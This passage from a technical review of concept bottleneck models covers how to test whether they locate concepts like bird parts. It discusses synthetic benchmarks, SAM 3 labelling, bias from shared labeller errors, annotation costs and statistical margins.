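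Both papers describe an S⁺ below 50% as worse than chance, which is the right baseline for a model that tosses a coin for each concept. But most concepts are absent from most birds, so a sensible guessing model would predict "absent" more often. A model that ignored the image and predicted "present" for a share p of the concepts would get S⁺ = p and S⁻ = 1 − p. *SUB* reports scores that nearly fit this pattern for a CBM with a separate network for each concept, with an S⁺ of 0.39% and an S⁻ of 100%.

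A better check is whether a model predicts the inserted attribute more often than the removed one. The guesser would predict both equally often.

| Source | Model | Training labels | Inserted attribute predicted | Removed attribute still predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SUB* | Independent CBM | Class-level | 40.8% | 48.4% |
| *SUB* | Joint CBM | Class-level | 34.3% | 46.0% |
| *SUB* | Concept embedding model | Class-level | 45.7% | 12.8% |
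| *SUB* | Independent CBM | Per-image | 32.8% | 26.4% |
| *SUB* | Joint CBM | Per-image | 27.1% | 32.9% |
| Alshami and colleagues | Standard CBM | Class-level | 28.3% | 38.8% |
| Alshami and colleagues | Concept embedding model | Class-level | 32.6% | 47.7% |
| Alshami and colleagues | Autoregressive CBM | Class-level | 33.9% | 49.8% |
| *SUB* | People | – | 94.0% | 3.2% |

All six of Alshami and colleagues' models, including the three not shown, predicted the removed attribute more often than the one present. This would be expected if the models recognise the species and output its usual attributes, although guessing that favours common attributes could produce a weaker version of this pattern.

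The comparison also changes the assessment of one model. *SUB* rates its concept embedding model as below chance at 45.7%, but that model predicted the removed attribute only 12.8% of the time, so it clearly responded to the change. Alshami and colleagues' model of the same design did not respond. It agreed with CUB's usual labels on 96% of concepts, compared with only 81% for the model in *SUB*, so its closer fit to the species lists may explain the failure. However, the two studies trained their models separately, so other differences could be responsible.

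On balance, replacing class-level labels with per-image ones helped the independent CBM. Its S⁺ score worsened from 40.8% to 32.8%, but its rate for the removed attribute, which should be low, fell much further, from 48.4% to 26.4%.

A random guess is less likely to be right for CLIP and similar models than for the concept embedding model. They had to choose one option from a group, such as all crown colours, or "none", so chance was 9.3%. The best of them chose the inserted attribute in 46.8% of images, which is five times chance. The concept embedding model's figure was almost the same, but below chance for that model.

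### Could the generated images be at fault?

People had little trouble with SUB's pictures, so a model's failure on SUB is probably not due to poor image quality. Volunteers given all the options in a group chose the inserted attribute 94.0% of the time. On the 17 attributes that SUB shares with the usual 112 concepts, raters judged 98.9% of SUB's labels correct, while CUB's workers agreed with only 57.5% of the class-level labels that mark these attributes as present. The 98.9% is slightly inflated because the same ratings were used to choose which attributes to keep.

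These checks show that a person can see the yellow crown, but not that a network trained on photographs handles FLUX's images normally. The natural control would be to run the same CBMs on generated birds with nothing changed. If they also missed the blue crown on an ordinary generated Blue Jay, the generator would be the likely cause. *SUB* doesn't report this test for its CBMs. The closest it comes is the first filtering step, which kept only the species that a different network recognised.

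Even so, image quality probably doesn't explain the whole result. Strange textures might make a model miss a yellow crown, but it is harder to see why they would make it predict a blue one.

The birds also change more than intended. Volunteers recognised the original bird in over 90% of the images for only 10 of the 33 species, and in half or fewer for 6 species. *SUB* argues that this matters little as long as the new attribute is visible. That is true of S⁺, but the unintended changes make it harder to say that only one attribute changed. SUB also has no matching picture of the same bird before the change, so a tester can't measure how much the change affected a concept score, as they can with FunnyBirds.

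SUB also takes its vocabulary from CUB. It contains red breasts and pink crowns, but a CBM with the usual 112 concepts doesn't predict either, so only 17 of SUB's 32 attributes can be used to evaluate it. The filtering removed attributes that were difficult for InternVL, which are probably among the more interesting ones to test. SUB is a valuable check on what models learned from CUB, but it can't show whether a method works on anything other than birds.

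### Masks from a noun phrase

Automatic labels avoid the problem of realism because the photographs are real. The most relevant tool is SAM 3, which Meta released in November 2025. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, describe a model that takes a short noun phrase, such as "striped cat", and returns a mask for every matching object. It splits the task in two:

p(this object matches) = p(this object matches | the phrase applies somewhere in the image) × p(the phrase applies somewhere in the image)

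The second factor corresponds to a per-image label and the first to a region annotation, so one tool could in principle supply both.

In SA-Co/Gold, the benchmark's main part, three people outlined the objects for each phrase from scratch, without seeing SAM 3's output. The benchmark also has many phrases that don't apply to the image but easily could, and most of these have one human label. One section tests attributes by swapping one word in a phrase, so an image of a pink rose is also paired with "red rose" and "pink flamingo".

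The combined score is the presence score multiplied by the mask quality score. Presence is the correlation between the model's yes-or-no answers and the human ones, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. Mask quality is an F1 score out of 100 for phrases that do apply.

| Part of the benchmark | Labeller | Presence | Mask quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of SA-Co/Gold | SAM 3 | 0.82 | 66.1 | 54.1 |
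| All of SA-Co/Gold | People | 0.94 | 77.0 | 72.8 |
| Attributes | SAM 3 | 0.76 | 72.0 | 54.9 |
| Attributes | People | 0.95 | 84.4 | 80.2 |

SAM 3 outlines objects with attributes fairly well, but it is much worse than people at detecting whether the attribute phrase applies at all, which is what a concept dataset needs. Carion and colleagues partly fixed this by training a language model to check for missed objects and using its predictions of presence, which raised the attribute score to 71.1.

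The human scores overstate typical agreement because they compare the two annotators who agreed best on each phrase. On the images with three annotations, the combined human score falls from 76.2 to 55.5 if the pair is chosen at random. SAM 3 has a similar advantage because its masks are compared with the closest of the three annotations. Some of the disagreement is about boundaries, such as whether a mirror includes its frame. Annotators would have the same difficulty deciding where a bird's throat ends and its breast begins.

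It is unclear how well SAM 3 would mark a beak or a foot, because the benchmark has no section for parts of objects. Size alone may not be an obstacle, since SAM 3 resizes images to 1,008 by 1,008 pixels, and at that scale the average bird's foot in PartImageNet would cover about the area of a 92-by-92-pixel square. Phrasing is more of a limitation. SAM 3 accepts at most two attributes, so "striped blue wing" already reaches that limit, and Carion and colleagues report that it performs poorly on unfamiliar specialist terms, including medical ones. About 93% of the phrases in SA-Co/Gold also appeared in SAM 3's training data, so the table is weak evidence of how well it handles new vocabulary.

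In *ConceptSeg-R1*, Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2026) argue that SAM 3 and similar models mainly handle things recognisable from their own appearance. They put medical lesions in a harder category, where the target stands out only by contrast with its surroundings. Some of CUB's concepts may be hard for a related reason, since judging whether a bill is as long as the head requires comparing two parts.

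### Boxes and similarity scores as training labels

Some CBMs already train on automatic labels. *VLG-CBM* (2024) uses an object detector that accepts free text. The detector searches the training images for each concept on a list and draws boxes around what it finds. VLG-CBM uses these detections to remove concepts that aren't visual and then to train the concept layer, which can sit on top of any existing image network. Training with boxes does not guarantee good localisation, since VLG-CBM came last of twelve methods on CUB in Yan and colleagues' comparison.

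Other methods use CLIP, which has no boxes. Its score for a concept is the similarity of two vectors, one for the image I and one for the text T:

S(I, T) = ⟨image vector of I, text vector of T⟩

A high CLIP score means that the picture and the words tend to go together, but the concept may not be visible. This fits the finding by Kazmierczak and colleagues that CLIP scores a bird's part about the same whether or not it is visible. The average score was nearly a fifth lower for species that lack the part. In half of the comparisons on CUB, photographs where the part was not visible scored higher than photographs of the same species where it was. The rate was 40% on both MonuMAI and ImageNet, so the problem isn't limited to birds.

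When used as a labeller, CLIP comes close to reproducing class-level labels. Kazmierczak and colleagues propose a correction that splits CLIP's internal activity into a part located on the object and a part from its context, and keeps only the object part.

### When the labeller and the model make the same mistakes

Automatic labels are riskier in a test set than in a training set. If CLIP labels the test images and a concept bottleneck model built on CLIP predicts those labels, the two may agree because they make the same mistakes.

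The effect is easy to work out for yes-or-no labels. Let e be the labeller's error rate, d the model's error rate, and q the share of cases in which both are wrong, all measured against human judgement. The model matches the automatic label when both are right or both are wrong, so

measured accuracy = 1 − e − d + 2q

The true accuracy is 1 − d, so the measured accuracy is too high when 2q > e, that is, when the model repeats more than half of the labeller's mistakes.

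Errors in automatic labels can make a worse model score higher than a better one. Suppose an automatic labeller is wrong 10% of the time. Model A is wrong 20% of the time and repeats all of the labeller's mistakes, so its accuracy measured against those labels is 90%. Model B is wrong only 15% of the time, but its mistakes are unrelated to the labeller's, so its measured accuracy is 78%, 12 points below Model A's.

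Shared mistakes are likely where the training data overlap. SAM 3's training sources include Fashionpedia, iNaturalist's wildlife photographs, and ImageNet. PartImageNet and RIVAL10 also draw their images from ImageNet, and many CBMs start from networks trained on it. SAM 3 and CLIP both learned from huge numbers of captioned web images, too. If captions tend to mention wheels whenever a car is in view, both models could learn to detect wheels on a car whose wheels are hidden. No study has yet measured how often SAM 3 and a CBM make the same mistakes about concepts.

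The same reasoning applies to regions. A model like EA-CBM, trained on SAM 3's masks and then scored against them, would score higher for reproducing SAM 3's consistent errors, such as including part of the breast in the throat.

People could measure this directly by labelling a sample of the photographs. The sample should be random, with extra photographs for rare concepts, and the annotators shouldn't see the automatic labels, since people tend to accept a plausible suggestion. For each model, the tester subtracts its accuracy against the human labels from its accuracy against the automatic labels on the same sample. This difference estimates 2q − e, and subtracting it from the model's accuracy on the full test set removes the bias. Each model needs its own correction because each shares a different number of mistakes with the labeller.

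The sample of human-checked labels doesn't have to be large. If the automatic labeller has error rate e and humans check n independent labels, the standard error of the correction is at most about √(e/n). With a 10% error rate and 1,000 checked labels, that is 1 percentage point. Scoring a model with 80% accuracy on the 1,000 human labels alone would give a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the automatic labels would add little. With a 2% error rate, the correction's standard error would be under half a point, and the automatic labels would be well worth using.

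## What annotation would allow localisation to be tested more widely?

Human judgements are needed even where software does most of the labelling, so a new dataset has to settle what people should record. None of the datasets described earlier meets all seven of these requirements:

1. Label each image separately, and allow four answers: present, absent, not visible and unsure. "Not visible" describes the photograph, for example when a leaf covers the legs. "Unsure" describes the annotator, who may be unable to tell red from rufous. CUB puts both on one certainty scale. With separate answers, a tester can leave hidden parts out of a concept's score without also dropping the difficult cases. Doubtful labels can still help in training. Saralajew and colleagues gave CUB's labels a weight of 1 for "definitely", 0.75 for "probably", 0.4 for "guessing" and 0.1 for "not visible".

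2. Confirm absences. If a blank can mean that nobody looked, a tester can't count false positives. Checking every concept in every image is expensive, so a dataset can confirm absences in some images and mark the rest as unknown. The confirmed absences should include near misses, such as brown wings for the concept "red wing".

3. Mark a region for every concept that a test image shows. One mask of the wing can serve all concepts that apply to the whole wing, but smaller features need their own. The red patch on a male Red-winged Blackbird is at the shoulder, so a mask of the whole wing would accept a map that highlights the wingtip. Annotators should also outline the whole object and its other parts, because a test that covers a part needs comparable areas to cover elsewhere.

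4. Have at least three people judge each test image, and publish their separate answers. If each person is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three is wrong only 2.8% of the time. Raw agreement can be misleading for rare concepts. Two people who each mark a random 10% of the images will agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by computing (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), which is zero here. For regions, the average IoU between annotators shows what score a model could reasonably reach.

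5. Include images that break the usual co-occurrences. Suppose that black throats and orange wing patches are both present or both absent in 95% of bird photographs. A model that looks only at the patches would be right about the throat 95% of the time. A random test set of 400 photographs would have only about 20 exceptions, so it is better to collect 100 or more deliberately. Results for these should be separate, since a test set full of unusual birds no longer measures accuracy on ordinary ones.

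6. Choose enough concepts to identify the classes. The dataset's makers can check this by training a classifier on the true per-image labels alone and publishing its accuracy. PartImageNet, at about 12%, would fail this check.

7. Use the same scheme in several domains. Rankings of methods change between datasets, but so does the type of annotation. Yan and colleagues score localisation with points on CUB, boxes on MonuMAI and masks on PACO. If a method does better on buildings than on birds, the boxes may be part of the reason.

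### Concepts without a clear place

Some concepts have no region to mark. Yan and colleagues assign no region to 34 of CUB's 312 attributes, because these describe the size, shape or main colour of the whole bird. Their model still learns these attributes, but CTS excludes them. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Your Concepts*, likewise count 278 attributes that relate to a part of the bird.

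Whether a concept can be localised is partly a matter of choice. Yan and colleagues assign the colour of the underparts to a region made up of the belly, breast and throat, whereas Aysel and colleagues left such broad areas out of their location test. A dataset should therefore record whether each concept belongs to one part, several parts, the whole object, the surroundings or no particular place.

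For overall shape or colour, annotators can outline the whole object, such as a bird. A tester can then check whether the attribution falls on the bird or on the background, though this is a weaker test than checking whether it falls on a specific part such as the throat. Requiring the attribution to cover the whole bird would be too strict, since a model can recognise a mostly yellow bird from part of its plumage.

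Size is harder because a photograph rarely shows how big a bird is unless something else gives the scale, such as a leaf or a feeder. Attribution on the surroundings may therefore be legitimate. The sensible choice is to leave size out of the localisation score and state how many concepts this excludes. A tester can still check whether the size prediction changes when the same bird appears closer to the camera.

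Concepts about the surroundings have a location in the image, but they may cover a large area. Wan and colleagues' method limits each concept's activation to a soft spot around its peak and shrinks the spot during training. They acknowledge that this may not suit concepts such as the background. One of their examples explains "canoe" partly by "surrounding water", which annotators could mark well with a mask but not with a single point.

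### What points, boxes and masks cost

Aysel and colleagues prefer centre points to masks because points are much easier to mark and one point can serve every concept that describes the same part. In CUB, for example, 15 part locations cover 278 attributes.

Measured annotation times support this argument. In *What's the Point* (2015), workers took a median of 2.4 seconds to click on the first object of a class and 0.9 seconds for each further one. Boxes take longer. *Extreme clicking for efficient object annotation* (2017) reports 7 seconds per box when annotators click on the object's top, bottom, leftmost and rightmost points, and 34.5 seconds for the traditional method at the same quality. *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018) reports a similar average for extreme clicking on a large scale, 7.4 seconds per box.

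Masks take far longer to draw than boxes. *Pointly-Supervised Instance Segmentation* (2021) reports an average of 79.2 seconds to outline one object in COCO. It also proposes a faster method, in which an annotator draws a box and then says whether each of ten random points inside it is on the object. This takes 16 seconds, with 7 for the box and 0.9 for each point.

The table applies these times to a test set of 20,000 regions, 400 for each of 50 concepts. Having three annotators label every region would triple the total annotation time.

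| Annotation | Seconds per region | Hours for 20,000 regions | What it can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 2.4 | 13 | Whether the indicated area includes the part's centre |
| Box | 7 | 39 | Whether the map is roughly the right size and in the right place |
| Box and ten labelled points | 16 | 89 | About how much of the attribution is on the part, averaged over many images |
| Mask | 79.2 | 440 | How closely the map matches the part in each image |

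All these times are for whole objects, so they are only a rough guide to the times for parts. A beak may be quicker to outline than a dog, but a throat may be harder because it has no clear edge.

Deciding which concepts an image contains can take longer than marking them with points. In *What's the Point*, workers took 20 seconds per photograph to decide which of 20 object classes it showed, or about a second per class. At that rate, labelling 50 concepts in 4,000 photographs would take 56 hours, and judging whether a bird has a "rufous belly" surely takes longer than spotting a dog. Adding a click on each class that was present raised the time per photograph only from 20.0 to 22.1 seconds. Anyone who pays for per-image labels should therefore ask for points too.

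Points also allow a larger test set for the same amount of work. *Instance Segmentation with Point Supervision* (2019) calculates that about eight hours is enough to annotate 1,325 images with points or 122 with full masks. At a hit rate of 50%, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points with 1,325 images and 9 with 122.

### What a point cannot show

A point annotation can't show whether a map spreads beyond the part. Aysel and colleagues include a photograph of a White-breasted Nuthatch where the map for "grey leg" covers the bird's whole body. Under their location metric, a map confined to the leg and one that covers the whole bird can both pass.

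Wan and colleagues partly address this on CUB by comparing each concept's map with a version restricted to the area around the keypoint. The mismatch was 6.892 for a standard CBM and 0.959 for their model. But the keypoint doesn't indicate how large that area should be. An area the right size for an eye would be too small for a wing, and a model that learned to produce small spots has an advantage.

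The scheme with ten random points would measure spread more directly. Its purpose was to train models that outline objects, and they reached 94% to 98% of the performance they had with full masks. The same points could also estimate EPG. If B is the box, |B| is its number of pixels and N is the number of random points, then

estimated EPG = (|B| / N) × Σ A⁺(p) over the points on the part / Σ A⁺(p) over all pixels

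Every pixel in the box is equally likely to be chosen, so the estimate is right on average as long as the box contains the whole part. Ten points per photograph give a poor estimate for any one photograph but a useful average over several hundred.

A reasonable compromise would be to mark points in every test image and draw masks for a random subset. The masks would show how often maps that pass the point test spread far beyond the part.

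### Why results need a breakdown by region size

Masks and boxes also record the size of a part, which strongly affects hit rates. The table shows the percentage of CTS hits in Yan and colleagues' results, averaged over PACO, Pascal-Part, MonuMAI and CelebA.

| Region's share of the image | Sequential CBM | Concept embedding model | ProtoCBM | EA-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 43.6 | 44.3 | 33.2 | 79.9 |
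| Over 20% | 85.0 | 89.1 | 82.1 | 98.1 |

With FunnyBirds included, the three baselines hit 38.8% to 52.1% of the regions under 1%, and EA-CBM hits 83.8%. FunnyBirds has no regions over 5%, so it can't appear in the second row.

EA-CBM leads the best baseline by about 36 points on the smallest regions and 9 on the largest, so a test set of mostly large regions would show a much smaller gap between the methods. The same model's overall score also depends on the mix of region sizes. A method that hits 45% of small regions and 87% of large ones scores 53% on a test set where 80% of the regions are small, and 79% where 80% are large.

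Each size group also needs its own chance level. Chance gives about 72% for a region covering 20% of the image, which makes the baselines' 82% to 89% on large regions less impressive.

The number of cases in each group also matters. For MonuMAI's smallest regions, the four methods' hit rates are 28.1%, 40.6%, 43.8% and 65.6%. These match 9, 13, 14 and 21 hits out of 32, so the group may contain only 32 cases, which would give a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. CUB's results can't be broken down by region size because its annotations are points, which have no area.

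### Training needs far fewer regions than testing

Yan and colleagues trained EA-CBM with region annotations on only some of the training images, but kept all the concept and class labels. The table shows its CTS from one training run per setting. The last column gives the best score among the twelve other methods.

| Dataset | Images with regions at 5% | No regions | 5% | 25% | 100% | Best other method |
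|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 200 | 17.8 | 81.7 | 95.3 | 98.4 | 56.2 |
| MonuMAI | 53 | 49.2 | 78.1 | 89.2 | 91.3 | 64.5 |
| Pascal-Part | 260 | 35.6 | 86.1 | 89.0 | 89.7 | 59.5 |
| PACO | 619 | 39.9 | 69.2 | 80.3 | 83.6 | 56.0 |
| FunnyBirds | 2,250 | 33.2 | 97.8 | 99.1 | 99.6 | 88.2 |
| CelebA | 1,187 | 64.8 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 91.3 |

With regions marked on 5% of the images, EA-CBM beat every other method on all six datasets. On CUB, the regions were just squares around the part locations, sized by the part and the bird's bounding box. At the speeds above, marking 15 points and a box on each of 200 photographs would take less than two and a half hours.

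Concept labels are harder to do without. In another experiment, 5% of the images had both concept labels and regions, and the rest had only a class label. On MonuMAI, CTS fell to 67.9, still higher than any other method's. But the mean average precision for concepts was 47.2, compared with 77.2 when only the regions were limited and 81.5 with full annotation. The model could still find architectural elements fairly well but was much worse at telling which ones a building had.

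A project with a limited budget should therefore label concepts widely, mark regions on a small part of the training set, and spend most of the region budget on the test set. Training can work with crude squares, but a badly drawn region in the test set directly changes the score.

Different people should ideally mark the training and test regions, so that a model gets no credit for learning one group's habits. Researchers also need a few annotated validation images so they can choose settings without using the test regions.

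### How many test images are enough?

If a method hits a concept's region in a share p of n independent images, the 95% margin of error is approximately

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

At a hit rate of 50%, 100 images per concept give a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Halving the margin takes four times as many images, so 400 give about 5 points.

Some existing test sets are too small to support conclusions about single concepts. MonuMAI's 684 test pairs average about 46 for each of its 15 concepts, which gives a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. A part needs only 10 test objects to be included in PACO, so its margin could be about 31 points.

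Comparing two methods on the same images takes fewer images than these margins suggest. Suppose method A hits the region in 200 of 400 images and method B in 220. If the results are treated as separate samples, B's lead of 5 points has a margin of error of about 7 points, so it could be chance. But if the methods differ on only 60 images, with B alone hitting in 40 and A alone in 20, comparing them image by image gives a margin of about 4 points, and the lead is unlikely to be chance.

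All of this assumes independent cases, and pairs from the same photograph are not independent. CUB has 152,125 test pairs but only 5,794 test photographs, or about 26 pairs per photograph. A blurred or oddly posed bird can spoil all 26 at once. Many pairs also share a target, since "black wing", "striped wing" and "pointed wing" all have the same keypoints. If a photograph has m pairs and the correlation between their results is r, then

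effective number of pairs = total pairs / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

If the correlation were 0.2, CUB's 152,125 pairs would give about as much information as 25,000 independent pairs, and if it were 1, no more than 5,794, the number of photographs. Adding photographs therefore reduces the uncertainty more than adding concepts to the same photographs.

Researchers can account for this with a bootstrap. They draw photographs at random with replacement, keep all the pairs from each one, recompute the score, and repeat this many times. For MonuMAI, they should resample groups of photographs taken together, because several may show the same building. If the claim is about species that the test set doesn't include, they should resample species.

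Repeating the training doesn't replace this step. Yan and colleagues report that EA-CBM's CTS had a standard deviation of at most 0.8 points over three runs. That spread reflects randomness in training, not how much the score would change with other test photographs.

### What authors can report now

Much of this is possible without new annotation. A paper that tests localisation on an existing dataset could report:

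- whether the concept labels are class-level or per-image, which images and concepts remain after filtering, and which concepts have no region
- the attribution method and the network layer it uses, with results for at least one other method
- the size of the window or threshold, and the scores of a random peak and of a fixed guess at each part's usual position
- hit rates by part on CUB and by region size elsewhere, with the number of cases in each group
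- averages over concepts and over pairs, with margins from resampling whole images
- the share of cases in which the model both predicts the concept correctly and finds its region

Saralajew and colleagues also recommend reporting how well the true concept labels identify the class, and how well a simple classifier predicts the class from the model's concept scores alone. For models that use vectors, they would also report how much class information the vectors contain. These figures help readers judge whether a high class accuracy comes from the concepts.

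A single combined score hides useful detail. Alshami and colleagues define intervention risk as the sum of a leakage score, 1 − EPG and 1 − purity, where purity measures how distinctly each concept matches one of the model's outputs. They call it a heuristic and report the components separately. For the standard CBM on CUB, switching from Grad-CAM to Guided Grad-CAM would lower the risk by 0.37 without changing the model.

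CUB also allows an easy test that needs no attribution map. Researchers can compare a model's scores for "black tail" on photographs of the same species with and without a visible tail, as Kazmierczak and colleagues did with CLIP. If the scores are equally high, the model is probably inferring the tail's colour from something other than the tail.

Authors can publish the concept score and the position of the map's peak for every test pair. Other researchers could then apply a stricter window, group the results by region size or compare two methods photograph by photograph, without retraining the models.
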